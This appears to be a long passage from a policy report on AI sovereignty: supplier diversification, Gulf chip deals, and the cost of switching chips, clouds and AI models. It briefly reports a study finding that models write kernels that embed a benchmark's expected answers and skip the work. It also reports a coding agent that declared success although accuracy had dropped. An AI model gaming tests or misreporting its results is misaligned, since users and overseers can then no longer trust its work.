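A second protection is to use several suppliers, but how much this helps depends on whether they supply the same layer of the stack. Suppose each of three countries has a 5% chance of cutting off its customers in a given year, independently of the others. If a ministry buys its model from one, its cloud service from another and its chips from the third, the chance of losing at least one layer is about 14%. If it instead has two interchangeable models from different countries, the chance of losing both is 0.25%. Using different suppliers at different layers does limit how many layers one government can threaten to cut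 off at once, but the service needs a substitute at the same layer to keep running after a cutoff.

According to Tanner and colleagues, India uses cloud services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and a domestic company, and is considering accelerators from Google, AMD and Cerebras as well as Nvidia. This should help it bargain over prices, but it does little to protect India from an American export order, because all four chip designers are American.

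Woodward and Rogoyski recommend using suppliers from different producer countries, which for frontier models means the United States and China. Singapore has done this with cloud services, and CSET finds that both Google and Alibaba are expanding there. Malaysia announced in May 2025 that Huawei chips would power its national AI system, but quickly withdrew the plan under American pressure (Dale 2025, *Sovereign AI in 2025*). Mixing suppliers can therefore conflict with bargaining for access, because one supplier may demand that the customer give up the other.

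### Guarantees, pooled computers and scarce inputs

A contract with a company cannot override an export order, so a state that wants assured access needs an agreement with the supplier's government. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that the agreement should include published criteria for any restriction, consultation before one is imposed, exemptions for allies and remedies if access ends. Ninety days' notice would give the ministry enough time to get a replacement running before the service ended.

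Small states can share the cost of a fallback. Ten governments contributing 20 million euros each could build a 200 million euro centre that none could afford alone. Sharing works well for research and for training models in regional languages. It is less reliable in an emergency, because a cut-off like the one in June affects every member at once, and a centre sized for one country's hospitals could not serve ten.

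Tanner and colleagues also propose a "third AI stack", to which each country would contribute what it does best, such as Dutch chipmaking machines, Korean memory and Canadian minerals. They cite the aircraft maker Airbus and the physics laboratory CERN as precedents. They accept that the politics would be difficult, and several of the proposed members also belong to Pax Silica.

A state that controls a scarce input has something to withhold in return. The Netherlands has the chip-equipment maker ASML, and *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* notes that Qatar supplies over a third of the world's helium, which chip factories need. But this leverage is usually slow, because existing chips keep working, so it is more useful for negotiating long-term agreements than for ending a sudden crisis.

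### What the Gulf states obtained and accepted

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia have gone furthest in bargaining for access, offering money and energy that American companies want. The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, says no other class of investor is paying the 30 to 50 billion dollars that a gigawatt of computing capacity costs. The table compares the two countries' terms, as Dale and *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* describe them.

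| | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Obtained | Framework for a 5-gigawatt AI campus; preliminary deal for 500,000 Nvidia chips a year; access to OpenAI's models | Several hundred thousand Nvidia chips over five years; partnerships with Google Cloud and Qualcomm |
| Accepted on security | American export controls; security assurances to Washington | Security and reporting requirements on recent chip exports |
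| Accepted on China | G42, its main AI company, gave up partnerships with Huawei and other Chinese technology firms | No similar break; Huawei remains in its 5G network |
| Washington can still withhold | New chips, hosted models | New chips, hosted models |

Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024 on the condition that G42 break with Huawei. The break did not rule out all Chinese technology. A university in Abu Dhabi later worked with G42 on K2 Think, a model based on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen, and no contract seems to have prevented it. Abu Dhabi's fund MGX has also invested in Mistral.

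The pace of delivery gives Washington lasting leverage. By Woodward and Rogoyski's figures, 100,000 accelerators need 130 to 180 megawatts, so a 5-gigawatt campus could hold roughly three to four million. At 500,000 a year, filling it would take about six to eight years, though newer chips that use more power would shorten this. Washington could stop issuing licences at any point. Chips already installed would keep working, but the American companies that will operate part of the campus would have to obey an American order.

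Saudi Arabia's looser terms suggest that a large buyer can refuse some conditions. The two countries might get more by negotiating together, as they have done over oil, but they are building rival data centres instead.

Local data centres also do not stop foreigners from learning what a government asks its AI. A state oil company's queries could reveal how much it expects to produce and how it plans to protect itself against falling prices. If an American company keeps records of those queries, the CLOUD Act covers them too.

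Hosting American infrastructure has brought physical danger as well. In March 2026 Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the UAE and damaged a third in Bahrain (Soliman, 2026, *Iranian Attacks Need Not Change the Gulf's AI Ambitions*). CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI* reports that the Amazon infrastructure hosting Gulf banks was also processing targeting data for the American military, and that Washington had not meaningfully consulted Gulf governments about this. Iran attacked the UAE more fiercely than Saudi Arabia, but the UAE's AI agreements may not have been the reason, since it also had close ties to Israeli intelligence.

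### Can anyone guarantee access?

A promise of access may not outlast the government that makes it. The AI Diffusion Rule's promise to close allies lasted only four months. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and could still deny the service in a crisis afterward. Europe built its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington.

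Supporters of a domestic stack can claim Galileo as a precedent, but Europe, Russia and China together spent tens of billions of dollars on navigation systems that, unlike chips and AI models, do not need replacing every year or two. An imperfect guarantee has some value. If Washington honoured a promise of 90 days' notice only half the time, the ministry's expected loss from a cut-off would still fall by half. But a government may trust the promise and neglect its fallback.

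### Sovereignty as a product

Technology companies now sell "sovereign" clouds, models and data centres. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Brazilian researchers Grohmann and Costa Barbosa call this "sovereignty-as-a-service" and argue that it lets large technology companies take over the language of independence. Song and colleagues, who favour working with these companies, concede that such products can imitate autonomy while deepening dependence.

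Yew and colleagues compare them with twentieth-century oil agreements. Aramco, then an American company, presented its work in Saudi Arabia as a partnership that would modernise the country. Across the region, local workers mostly learned to operate foreign suppliers' machines, while engineering and research stayed abroad. So governments that later nationalised their oil still needed foreign experts.

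Nvidia has trained over 100,000 AI developers in India as part of its sovereign AI work there. It also promotes its NeMo software for building national models. NeMo is open source, but running it in production requires a licence that starts at $4,500 per accelerator each year, or $4.5 million for a ministry with 1,000 accelerators. Yew and colleagues suggest judging such programmes by whether people learn skills that work with other companies' tools and whether a country can change its models without the seller's software.

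The comparison has limits, as Yew and colleagues acknowledge. Oil companies came to extract something the host country already had, while AI companies bring the technology with them, which may leave the host in a weaker position. A government that nationalises an oilfield keeps the oil, but one that seizes a data centre gets accelerators that will soon be outdated, and it would need the same suppliers to replace them.

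Supporters of managed dependence can accept most of this criticism because they can use it to tell maker dependence from taker dependence. A government that lacks the staff to judge what it is buying will find the criticism harder to act on.

### Countries with little to offer

The Gulf states can bargain with capital that few others have. Yew and colleagues report that Fernando Filgueiras, a Brazilian political scientist, describes AI sovereignty in Latin America as a game between dependence and decolonisation, and points to the region's reliance on foreign infrastructure. On this view, bargaining may only preserve an unequal relationship on slightly better terms.

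Many poorer countries supply labour for AI, but this gives their governments little to bargain with, because companies can easily replace individual workers and move the work elsewhere. Scale AI, which prepares training data for model developers, paid its German-language workers $21.55 an hour and those working in Telugu, an Indian language, $1.43. It has also removed entire countries from its platform overnight without explanation.

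Song and colleagues reply that even a country with little computing power can negotiate. They cite Kenya, which works with large technology companies while setting local rules on data protection. Kenya also has geothermal energy to power data centres, an advantage many of its neighbours lack. Countries without such an asset could combine their demand. The African Union's members have included sovereign computing infrastructure in a joint declaration on AI, and an AI guide written by Rwanda and Singapore for a forum of 108 small states encourages them to pool demand and talent. Joint buying would help most if the members refused separate deals, which is hard when a supplier offers one of them a data centre.

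Open-weight models are another way to reduce dependence, since governments don't have to negotiate for access to them. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that adapting one to a national language costs less than ten million dollars. A government would still need electricity, accelerators and trained staff to keep the model running.

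## How hard is it to change chips or cloud provider?

The strategic case for exporting AI technology depends on buyers finding it slow or expensive to change suppliers. Chips and cloud services need separate tests because switching them affects different customers. Changing chips is mainly a problem for companies that train models or run data centres. If Anthropic moved Claude from Nvidia's accelerators to Google's, the doctor in Leipzig would probably not notice. Changing cloud provider is a problem for ministries and ordinary firms too.

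### From a line of code to a chip

Nvidia's CUDA software includes a programming language based on C++, a compiler, libraries of ready-made code, tools for finding errors, and programs that make thousands of chips work together on one model. Suppose a programmer wants to multiply two large tables of numbers, the most common operation in AI:

1. The programmer writes one line in a *framework*, usually PyTorch, which supplies standard building blocks for models.
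2. PyTorch calls a *library* written for the chip in use. Nvidia's are cuBLAS, for multiplying tables, and cuDNN, for other neural-network operations.
3. The library selects a *kernel*, a small program that carries out one operation on an accelerator.
4. The chip runs the kernel as machine instructions, which Nvidia's compiler has produced for that type of chip.

Other companies' chips use different instructions, so a compiled CUDA program cannot run on an AMD or Intel chip, as *HetGPU* (2025) explains.

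The CUDA language itself is fairly easy to replace. AMD's version, HIP, closely resembles it, and a tool called HIPIFY automatically translates CUDA source code into HIP, according to *HPCTransCompile* (2025). PyTorch users have even less to change, because AMD's edition keeps the device name "cuda" and sends the work to AMD's own libraries (*From the NYU Ultracomputer to Modern Exascale*, 2026). Many programmers have also stopped writing kernels in CUDA. At Meta, kernels in Triton, a language that compiles for several makers' chips, now outnumber those in CUDA, according to the company's *KernelEvolve* (2025).

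The libraries are harder to replace, because a kernel that is fast on one chip may be slow on another with a different memory layout. Meta estimates that an expert needs two to eight weeks to write and tune one kernel for one type of chip, and Meta needs thousands of kernels. A single missing kernel can prevent a whole model from running on a new chip. Meta's advertising models use over 200 operations just to prepare data. When Meta sent that work through separate servers, 99% of requests finished within 97 milliseconds, up from 61 and close to Meta's limit of 100.

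Networking also makes it harder to change chips, because chips that share a model constantly exchange partial results and each maker manages this exchange differently. In *From GPU to TPU with Coding Agents*, Sun, Uchôa and Assunção (2026) had an AI agent move a training program from an Nvidia chip to Google's TPUs. The model trained on one TPU reached 86.54% accuracy, almost exactly the original result. On four TPUs it reached only 84.89%, although the program finished without an error and the agent reported success. The likely cause was an old library that limited the size of each chip's corrections to the model before averaging them, whereas the original program limited the correction once for the whole batch.

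Finding such a fault takes an engineer who knows the chip, and far more engineers know Nvidia's. But customers who stay with Nvidia still face some of these costs. Meta says new generations of chips arrive every 12 to 18 months and often require new kernels, even from the same maker. The added cost of leaving Nvidia is therefore the cost of moving minus what the customer would have spent on the next upgrade.

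### What people found when they moved

Sun and colleagues moved ten small research projects to TPUs using Anthropic's Claude Code. Eight still produced their original results. The typical project took under two hours of the agent's time and about ten dollars in AI charges, but also needed human help two or three times. Of 70 attempts to run the programs, 53 failed, 26 of them without an error message. A single run of a finished program cost between 0.47 and 3.6 times as much as on the Nvidia chip, so some of the moves would never have paid for themselves. Each project fitted on one chip, so they were all much simpler than a frontier model.

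In October 2026, Google and Meta made the move easier by open-sourcing TorchTPU, which runs PyTorch directly on TPUs. Programmers can often switch by just replacing "cuda" with "tpu" in their code. *TorchTPU* (Basile, Voznesensky and colleagues, 2026) reports that 4,821 of 4,917 popular models ran without crashing. In a smaller set of 657 models, 638 gave numerical results that matched those from an Nvidia chip, though the test allowed language models a 10% difference in how well they predicted text. Training a large Qwen model on 64 TPUs was about 6% slower in PyTorch than in JAX, Google's own framework.

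Basile and colleagues acknowledge that peak speed still requires custom kernels. But even without them, one of the programs that Sun and colleagues tested trained 1.86 times faster with TorchTPU than on an Nvidia L4, and cost 25% less. The L4 is a small chip, so this result is weak evidence of how TPUs compare with Nvidia's best chips. Customers mostly rent TPUs from Google's cloud, so a company that switches from Nvidia to TPUs may become more dependent on a cloud provider.

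AMD sells chips that customers can put in their own data centres. *HipKittens* (2025) found that Triton and similar tools often failed to reach the chips' full speed, while the researchers' hand-built kernels did. AMD has nevertheless won large customers. Meta runs its advertising models on AMD chips, Nvidia chips and its own MTIA chips. Liang's *How AMD and Anthropic plan to build an AI factory* (2026) describes AMD's partnership with Anthropic as a new challenge to CUDA. According to Downing's *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding* (2026), Anthropic used its model Claude Mythos Preview to prepare AMD's MI355X chip for use in about three days, a job that could take 12 months. The work covered one model, and only the stage at which it reads a prompt before writing an answer.

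Moving to Huawei looks considerably harder. Yu (2026), in *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference*, describes running two DeepSeek-based models on a machine with 16 Ascend 910 chips. Both eventually worked correctly, but only after Yu had:

- made twelve changes to the source code of the software that runs models on Ascend chips;
- switched off several features that should have made the models faster, because they caused errors or crashes;
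- added a program that checked the service every 30 seconds and restarted it after a fault.

One of the models worked best with about four simultaneous streams of requests. With six, each ran at roughly a fifth of its earlier speed. Yu concludes that engineering work cost more than the hardware. The study covers one machine and two demanding models, and a simpler model would probably have caused less trouble. It doesn't include a controlled speed comparison against Nvidia, and Huawei may since have fixed some of the faults.

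### AI that writes the kernels

If AI can do the work of scarce engineers, Nvidia's software advantage could shrink quickly. Meta's KernelEvolve system is the best evidence that this has begun. Given a description of an operation, it writes many candidate kernels, tests them for correctness and speed, and uses the results to write better ones. It can also look up documentation, which lets it write kernels for Meta's own chips even though they are absent from public training data. It produced correct kernels for 160 operations on each of three types of chip and cut the work from weeks to hours.

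*AMDKernelVault* (2026) reported much weaker results. When researchers asked GPT-5 to turn PyTorch operations into kernels for AMD chips, 75.5% of its kernels compiled but only 24% gave correct answers. A far smaller model that the researchers trained for this task got 34% right. No model solved the hardest group of Triton kernels. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and newer models would surely do better. KernelEvolve's repeated testing probably also explains part of the difference, since it lets the system retry when a kernel is wrong.

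Tests can mislead, however. *LLM4LLM* (2026) warns that models sometimes write kernels that contain a benchmark's expected answers and skip the calculation. Its main tests therefore put each kernel into a real model and measure the whole system. Complete programs are harder to translate than single kernels. *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (2026) identifies the links between files and the instructions for assembling a program as the main obstacles to translating a whole project. People also often lack tests to check the result. Sun and colleagues collected 148 research projects and found that only seven came with tests from their authors.

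Companies disagree about how much of Nvidia's advantage remains. 快科技's *NVIDIA最深的护城河要凉* (2026), a Chinese news report, cites an AMD executive as saying that customers now hardly mention CUDA because they work in higher-level software that hides it. 凤凰网科技's *英伟达护城河告急* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by Business Insider, describes a start-up that used AI agents to build CUDA-like software for another company's chip in ten hours. It also says that internal Amazon documents called CUDA a main barrier to the use of Amazon's own chips. Amazon's documents are more persuasive evidence, since a company has little reason to exaggerate a rival's strength to its own staff, but they may predate the latest AI tools. Nvidia also uses these tools to develop CUDA faster, so they will not necessarily close the gap.

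### What holds a cloud customer

The most thorough evidence on cloud services comes from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which investigated the market from October 2023 to July 2025. It examined market shares, prices and profits, and took evidence from providers and customers on barriers to switching. The CMA's *Cloud services market investigation summary of final decision* (2025) reports that fewer than 1% of customers change provider each year. Large customers more often use several providers at once, but still tend to spend most of their money with one.

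One barrier is the *egress fee*, which a provider charges for moving data out of its cloud. Suppose the ministry from the earlier example stores two petabytes and its provider charges five cents a gigabyte. Taking everything out would cost 100,000 euros, less than 1% of the 15 million euro cost of the whole move. The fees matter more to small customers with a lot of data, and to anyone running a service across two clouds, who pays every time data moves from one to the other.

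Proprietary managed services are usually a bigger obstacle. A customer that rents a plain virtual computer can find a similar one elsewhere. But many customers rent a database that the provider runs, updates and backs up, and that has its own commands and security settings. To leave, they may have to rewrite every application that uses it. The CMA found that such differences make it hard for customers to compare, replace or combine services.

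Providers also offer discounts to customers who promise to spend a minimum amount. If the ministry promised 8 million euros a year for three years, then moved half of its 10 million euros of annual work to another provider after the first year, it would use 5 million a year but still owe 8 million. The CMA concluded that these agreements do not currently harm competition, because rivals can profitably offer better deals. The agreements can still make it hard for an individual customer to leave before the contract ends.

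Software licences work differently because the software's provider may also own a cloud. Microsoft sometimes charges Amazon and Google more for products such as Windows Server than it charges some of its own cloud customers. Customers who already have licences for some of these products usually cannot use those licences on Amazon's or Google's cloud. A ministry that depends on Microsoft's software may therefore find Microsoft's cloud cheaper even if computing costs the same everywhere.

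Staff skills are the last barrier. An administrator who has spent ten years with Amazon's tools will be slower with Google's and more likely to make a mistake that exposes data. A ministry can retrain its staff, but it needs them to keep the old system running in the meantime.

The CMA found that Amazon and Microsoft, each with 30 to 40% of the market for basic cloud infrastructure, had earned returns well above their cost of capital for years. It calculated that British customers, who spent £10.5 billion in 2024, would overpay by about £500 million a year if prices were 5% too high, but it did not estimate how much they actually overpay. Both companies objected to the findings, according to ITPro's *‘Misses the mark’: Microsoft, AWS hit out at CMA cloud competition report*.

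Customers may stay because they are satisfied, so the low switching rate alone does not prove lock-in. Many told the CMA that they value their provider's quality and new products. But many also thought that the costs of switching or using several clouds outweighed the benefits, which suggests that some would move if those costs were lower.

### Rules that make leaving cheaper

The CMA's investigators recommended that it consider giving Amazon and Microsoft "strategic market status", a legal designation that would have let it impose binding rules on their cloud businesses. In March 2026 its board chose to accept voluntary steps on fees and technical barriers instead. It also announced an investigation of Microsoft's business software, to start in May, because it had seen no real progress on licensing. The law firm Macfarlanes asks in *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations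 raises questions* whether the CMA is making enough use of its powers. The companies' promises to the regulator are not binding, as Tech Policy Press' *UK Cloud Regulator Opts for Voluntary Commitments Launches Microsoft Investigation* stresses, but both companies agreed to write the new terms on fees into British customers' contracts, which the customers could enforce.

The EU has gone further with its Data Act, whose rules on switching have applied since September 2025. A provider can require at most two months' notice from a customer who wants to leave. It must then normally complete the move within 30 days, or within seven months if it can show that 30 days is technically impossible. Until 12 January 2027 it may charge the customer no more than the switch costs it, and after that date it may not charge for switching at all.

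| What holds the customer | EU Data Act | British steps announced in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Data transfer fees | No fee for switching from January 2027; fees at cost for using two clouds together | No fee for switching, for at least 180 days; lower fees for using two clouds together |
| Managed services | Providers must let customers export their data, and open their interfaces or help customers rebuild the service elsewhere | Direct links between the largest clouds; a way for rivals to request technical changes |
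| Promised spending | Contracts may still include penalties for leaving early | None |
| Software licences | No direct rule on what Microsoft charges rival clouds | Investigation of Microsoft's business software |
| Staff skills | None | None |

The steps in the last column come from the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026). Both sets of rules have the most effect on data transfer fees, which are a small part of a large customer's moving cost. In the ministry's case, removing the fee would lower the maximum its supplier could charge by only 20,000 euros a year over five years. The rules on interfaces could eventually save much more, but standards take years to write, and nobody can standardise a service that customers choose mainly for a feature its rivals lack.

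AI agents may also reduce the engineering work of moving between clouds, and the CMA expects them to do so at least to some degree. For now, though, the migration tools that providers offer, such as one Microsoft released in November 2025, mainly help customers move from their own machines into the cloud. Providers have an obvious reason to build these before tools that help customers leave.

### Who can leave, and what this means for exporters

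Large customers can switch more easily because much of the cost of moving is the same however many chips they use. Suppose it costs 10 million dollars to adapt a company's software to a new chip. A developer that spends a billion dollars a year on computing would recover this within a year if the new chips were 1% cheaper to run. A ministry that spends 10 million a year would need four years even if they were 25% cheaper, and by then the chips would be out of date. Meta and Anthropic also employ engineers who can do the work and negotiators who can use the threat of leaving to get a better price, while most ministries and ordinary firms have neither.

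A ministry that runs a popular open-weight model on its own servers would have an easier time changing chips, because large companies and volunteers have already adapted many such models to several kinds of chip. It would still have to buy new hardware and test the model on it, but it would not have to write kernels.

This suggests that cloud contracts are better than chip sales at keeping foreign customers on American technology. The claim that adopting American AI is "nearly impossible to reverse" looks exaggerated for a large developer's chips. It is more plausible for a health ministry that has built its records system on Amazon's managed services, although even the ministry could switch if it spent enough years and money. Washington loses influence when a customer leaves Nvidia for Huawei, but loses little when the customer chooses AMD or Google, which are also American. Yu's experience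 suggests that moving to Huawei is still the hardest of these switches.

The evidence gives some support for withholding chips from China. Large Chinese developers have the engineers to leave CUDA, and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that AI agents and the programming language TileLang make chip software easier to write. Selling these developers Nvidia chips would therefore probably not keep them dependent on Nvidia for long. But if CUDA is easier to replace, cutting them off from Nvidia also does less damage, and export controls have to work mainly by limiting how many good chips China can get.

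Better data could settle much of this. For chips, researchers would need to move the same large commercial system from Nvidia to AMD and to Huawei, with and without AI agents, and publish the staff hours, the speed per dollar spent and the faults over the following year. Companies have made such moves but rarely publish the failures. For cloud services, the end of switching fees in Europe in January 2027 will provide a test. If fewer than 1% of European customers still switch each year after that, the fees were not what kept them from switching. Amazon and Microsoft have agreed to tell the CMA how many British customers use the new terms, which would allow a comparison with Britain. For exporters, the most useful evidence would be what foreign buyers of Nvidia chips order next in countries where Huawei can offer enough chips at a lower price, but Huawei has had too few chips to sell for anyone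 to test this.

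## How hard is it to change models or applications?

A company that stops using Nvidia's chips or Amazon's cloud usually has to adapt its software and retrain its staff. Switching AI models looks trivial by comparison. OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, offers hundreds of models through one standard interface, so a programmer can switch by changing the model's name in the request. OpenRouter can also send requests to a backup model if the first one fails. Sceptics therefore doubt that controlling a model gives anyone much power over its users.

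### The sceptics' case

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Some falls have been much steeper. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents less than 18 months later. At 13-fold a year, the cost would have fallen less than 50-fold over that period. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the usual decline at five- to ten-fold a year, but also finds that the price of running the best available models is rising.

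Leading AI companies don't stay ahead for long. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found that Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share of use on OpenRouter at some point in 2025. None of the ten most popular models in December had existed in February. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a leaked 2023 Google memo saying that the leading labs had "no moat", meaning nothing to stop rivals from overtaking them.

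Finally, providers cannot change or retire an open-weight model that customers already run, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK's AI Security Institute. James Lewis, writing for CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that this appeals to customers who no longer trust American suppliers, because no country can suddenly ban the models' use.

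Lewis is right about the copies, but a government can still forbid companies under its jurisdiction to host or use them. Washington debated and rejected a ban on open-weight models in the summer of 2026, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) advises Britain not to copy any American restrictions on Chinese models, because doing so would hurt small firms that cannot afford American models. It cites an estimate by the investment firm a16z that about 80% of start-ups using open models rely on Chinese ones.

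Falling prices also free customers less than the sceptics suggest. Suppose a hospital pays 200,000 euros a year for a model, a rival would charge 20,000, and moving would cost 300,000 once. The hospital would recover the cost of moving in 20 months. If both prices fell 13-fold and the cost of moving stayed the same, the rival would save it only about 14,000 a year, and recovering the cost would take nearly 22 years, so the hospital would have less reason to leave. In practice many customers use the savings to buy better models or do more work, so their bills may not fall much. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, adds that frontier companies' models are also getting cheaper at any given level of performance, which makes open models less of a threat to those companies.

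### What has to change along with the model

If the software firm behind the Leipzig hospital's assistant wanted to replace Claude with another model, it could change the model name in its requests within minutes, but the hospital could not safely use the modified assistant right away.

| Tie to the old model | Work needed to change | What would make it easier |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Rewrite instructions that suit the old model's habits | Short instructions that do not rely on those habits |
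| Tests | Have doctors check the new model's summaries | A stored set of notes with summaries that doctors have approved |
| Fine-tuned version | Train the new model on the hospital's own examples | Keeping the examples, or fine-tuning an open-weight model and keeping the result |
| Agent tools | Reconnect patient records and ordering systems, then test each action | A common standard for connections |
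| Stored memory | Move what the assistant has recorded about its users and their work | Notes in plain text that the hospital can export |
| Security approval | Repeat the risk assessment and agree new contracts | Approving a backup model in advance |
| Bundling | Pay separately for a model that used to come with office software or a cloud contract | Separate prices for each product |

*Fine-tuning* means training an existing model further on a customer's own examples. With a closed model, the supplier normally keeps the altered weights, so a customer that switches suppliers has to pay for the training again.

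If access is cut off suddenly, approval is probably the most serious of these ties. An engineer may need only a few days to rewrite prompts, but a hospital that has never assessed the replacement model could need months before it can lawfully use that model to process patients' notes. The hospital could prepare by approving a backup, testing it every few months and otherwise leaving it unused, which would cost little compared with building a model.

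The tie between models and clouds has weakened. For most of 2025, Amazon and Google sold Anthropic's models while Microsoft's Azure cloud sold OpenAI's, so a customer changing models might have needed a contract with another cloud company. Demirer and colleagues note that Azure has since added Anthropic's models. In late 2025 most closed models still had only one host, while 14 open models had at least ten each.

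### How often customers actually switch

Demirer and colleagues, some of whom work for Microsoft or Amazon, studied OpenRouter's public figures and Azure's records of which models each firm used. In the Azure records, which run from July 2023 to June 2025, the share of firms using several models in a given month rose from about 25% to nearly 50%. But most of these firms still did over 90% of their work with one model, which suggests that they were mainly experimenting with the others.

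These figures count models, not suppliers. OpenAI made nearly all the widely used models on Azure at the time, so a firm that used two OpenAI models counted as using several models. The figures also counted a firm that used OpenAI's model on Azure and Claude on Amazon as using only one. The data therefore show how firms divide their work between models better than they show how much firms depend on one company.

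OpenRouter's figures show competition between suppliers more clearly. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of its predecessor fell almost as much as use of the new model rose, while rival models lost very little. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025), an earlier paper based on three months of OpenRouter data, suggests several possible reasons, including brand loyalty and coding tools that work especially well with Claude. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, released the same month, also grew quickly without visibly taking business from its rivals.

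In mid-2025, the investment firm Menlo Ventures surveyed about 150 technical leaders. Only 11% had changed supplier over the past year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same supplier. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so it is not a neutral source, but its figures are consistent with what happened on OpenRouter.

This weakens the sceptics' argument from turnover. Some of the new models at the top of the rankings replaced older ones from the same company. The companies' market shares also changed a great deal, but in a fast-growing market, new customers can cause such changes even if every existing customer stays. OpenRouter's traffic grew from about 50 billion to over 250 billion *tokens* (the short pieces of text that models process) a day between January and April 2025, according to Fradkin.

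*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah et al., 2025), a study by OpenRouter and a16z, tracked groups of users who started with a model in the same month. Most groups shrank quickly. The most loyal included people who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, about 40% of whom were still using that model in the fifth month. Aubakirova and colleagues argue that users stay when a model is the first to solve an important problem for them, because they then build their systems around it. But even in these groups most users had left by the fifth month, some perhaps for a newer model from the same company. Some people who left DeepSeek's models later came back, so trying an alternative cannot have been very hard for them.

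Customers seem to respond less to price than they would if models were interchangeable. Across models on OpenRouter, Aubakirova and colleagues found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5 to 0.7% more use. Demirer and colleagues compared companies hosting the same open model and found that a 10% price cut brought roughly 12% more use. Some of that difference arose because OpenRouter's software can automatically choose a cheaper host. But a customer who switches hosts also keeps the same model, and so has much less to test than one who switches models.

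OpenRouter users have chosen a service that makes switching easy, and many are programmers at young companies. A ministry would almost certainly switch less often. These studies also can't show whether customers stay because leaving is hard or because they like what they have. Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost about 90% less than closed ones with similar benchmark scores, yet open models' share of use on OpenRouter fell from 45% in August 2025 to 25% in December. Closed models may be better in ways that benchmarks don't measure, or customers may distrust cheaper models without having tested them.

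### How far behind are open-weight models?

An open-weight model is a useful fallback only if it can do the work. On 23 July 2026, the British and American government institutes that test AI models published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Besides the software flaws described earlier, they gave Moonshot's Kimi K3 a simulated company network to attack, in 32 steps that would have taken a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the two strongest closed models.

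Kimi K3 was still well ahead of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released only a month earlier, which reached step 11. The institutes had turned off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary users would have got less help with an attack from those models. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights under its own licence after the test.

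A separate AISI study found that the open model GLM-5.2 performed as well on cyber tasks as closed models from four to seven months earlier. Open models had been six to ten months behind through most of 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI used its own combined measure of cyber ability and estimated that the best open model was six to seven months behind (Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The two studies used different tests, so they do not show that the gap widened again.

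The gap in general ability is smaller. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes the day an open model's weights came out and counts back to the first public closed model with the same score or better. By this measure:

- Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024;
- DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025;
- Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026;
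- Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November 2026;
- Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind on 1 December 2026.

The lag grows until a better open model appears. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, although the model had not changed. The lag has not narrowed steadily since 2024 in these figures, which exclude stronger models that the closed labs have not released. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also found that, on a leaderboard where people compare answers, the best closed model's lead grew from 0.5% in August 2024 to 3.3% in March 2026.

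Whether it matters that open models trail closed ones by a few months depends on the work. If a closed model could summarise a patient's notes well enough in June, an open model of the same quality will probably be available by the end of the year, and the hospital can then keep using it for as long as its needs stay the same. Much of today's use doesn't require the best model either. Demirer and colleagues found that in late 2025, at least 90% of tokens on OpenRouter went through models that scored well below the best one available. Translation needed much less capable models than programming did. Mozilla estimates that both open and closed models can handle tasks that would take a person less than eight hours, and that open models match closed ones on longer tasks about four months later.

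Cyber defence is different because attackers can improve too. A ministry with a six-month-old model might miss flaws that an attacker with the newest one can find. A supplier that controls a frontier model could therefore have real power over customers who use it for cyber defence, even if every other customer could easily switch.

### The chips a downloaded model needs

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes when stored at four bits each. An Nvidia H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the parameters alone would fill about ten chips. The system also needs memory for every conversation in progress, and it needs many chips working together to answer quickly, which helps explain why Moonshot recommends at least 64. AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. At $30,000 each, 64 chips would cost the hospital $1.9 million,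 not including servers, networking, electricity or staff.

The hospital could choose a smaller model. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that can run on a single consumer graphics card trail frontier models by a year or less. Such a model may be good enough for summarising notes, though not for the hardest work.

A customer could rent Kimi K3 from a company that hosts the model. By December 2025, OpenRouter listed 90 companies that ran models for others, up from 27 a little over a year earlier. Competition between these hosts protects customers from high prices, but it protects them less from a government order, because the same government may have authority over many of the hosts.

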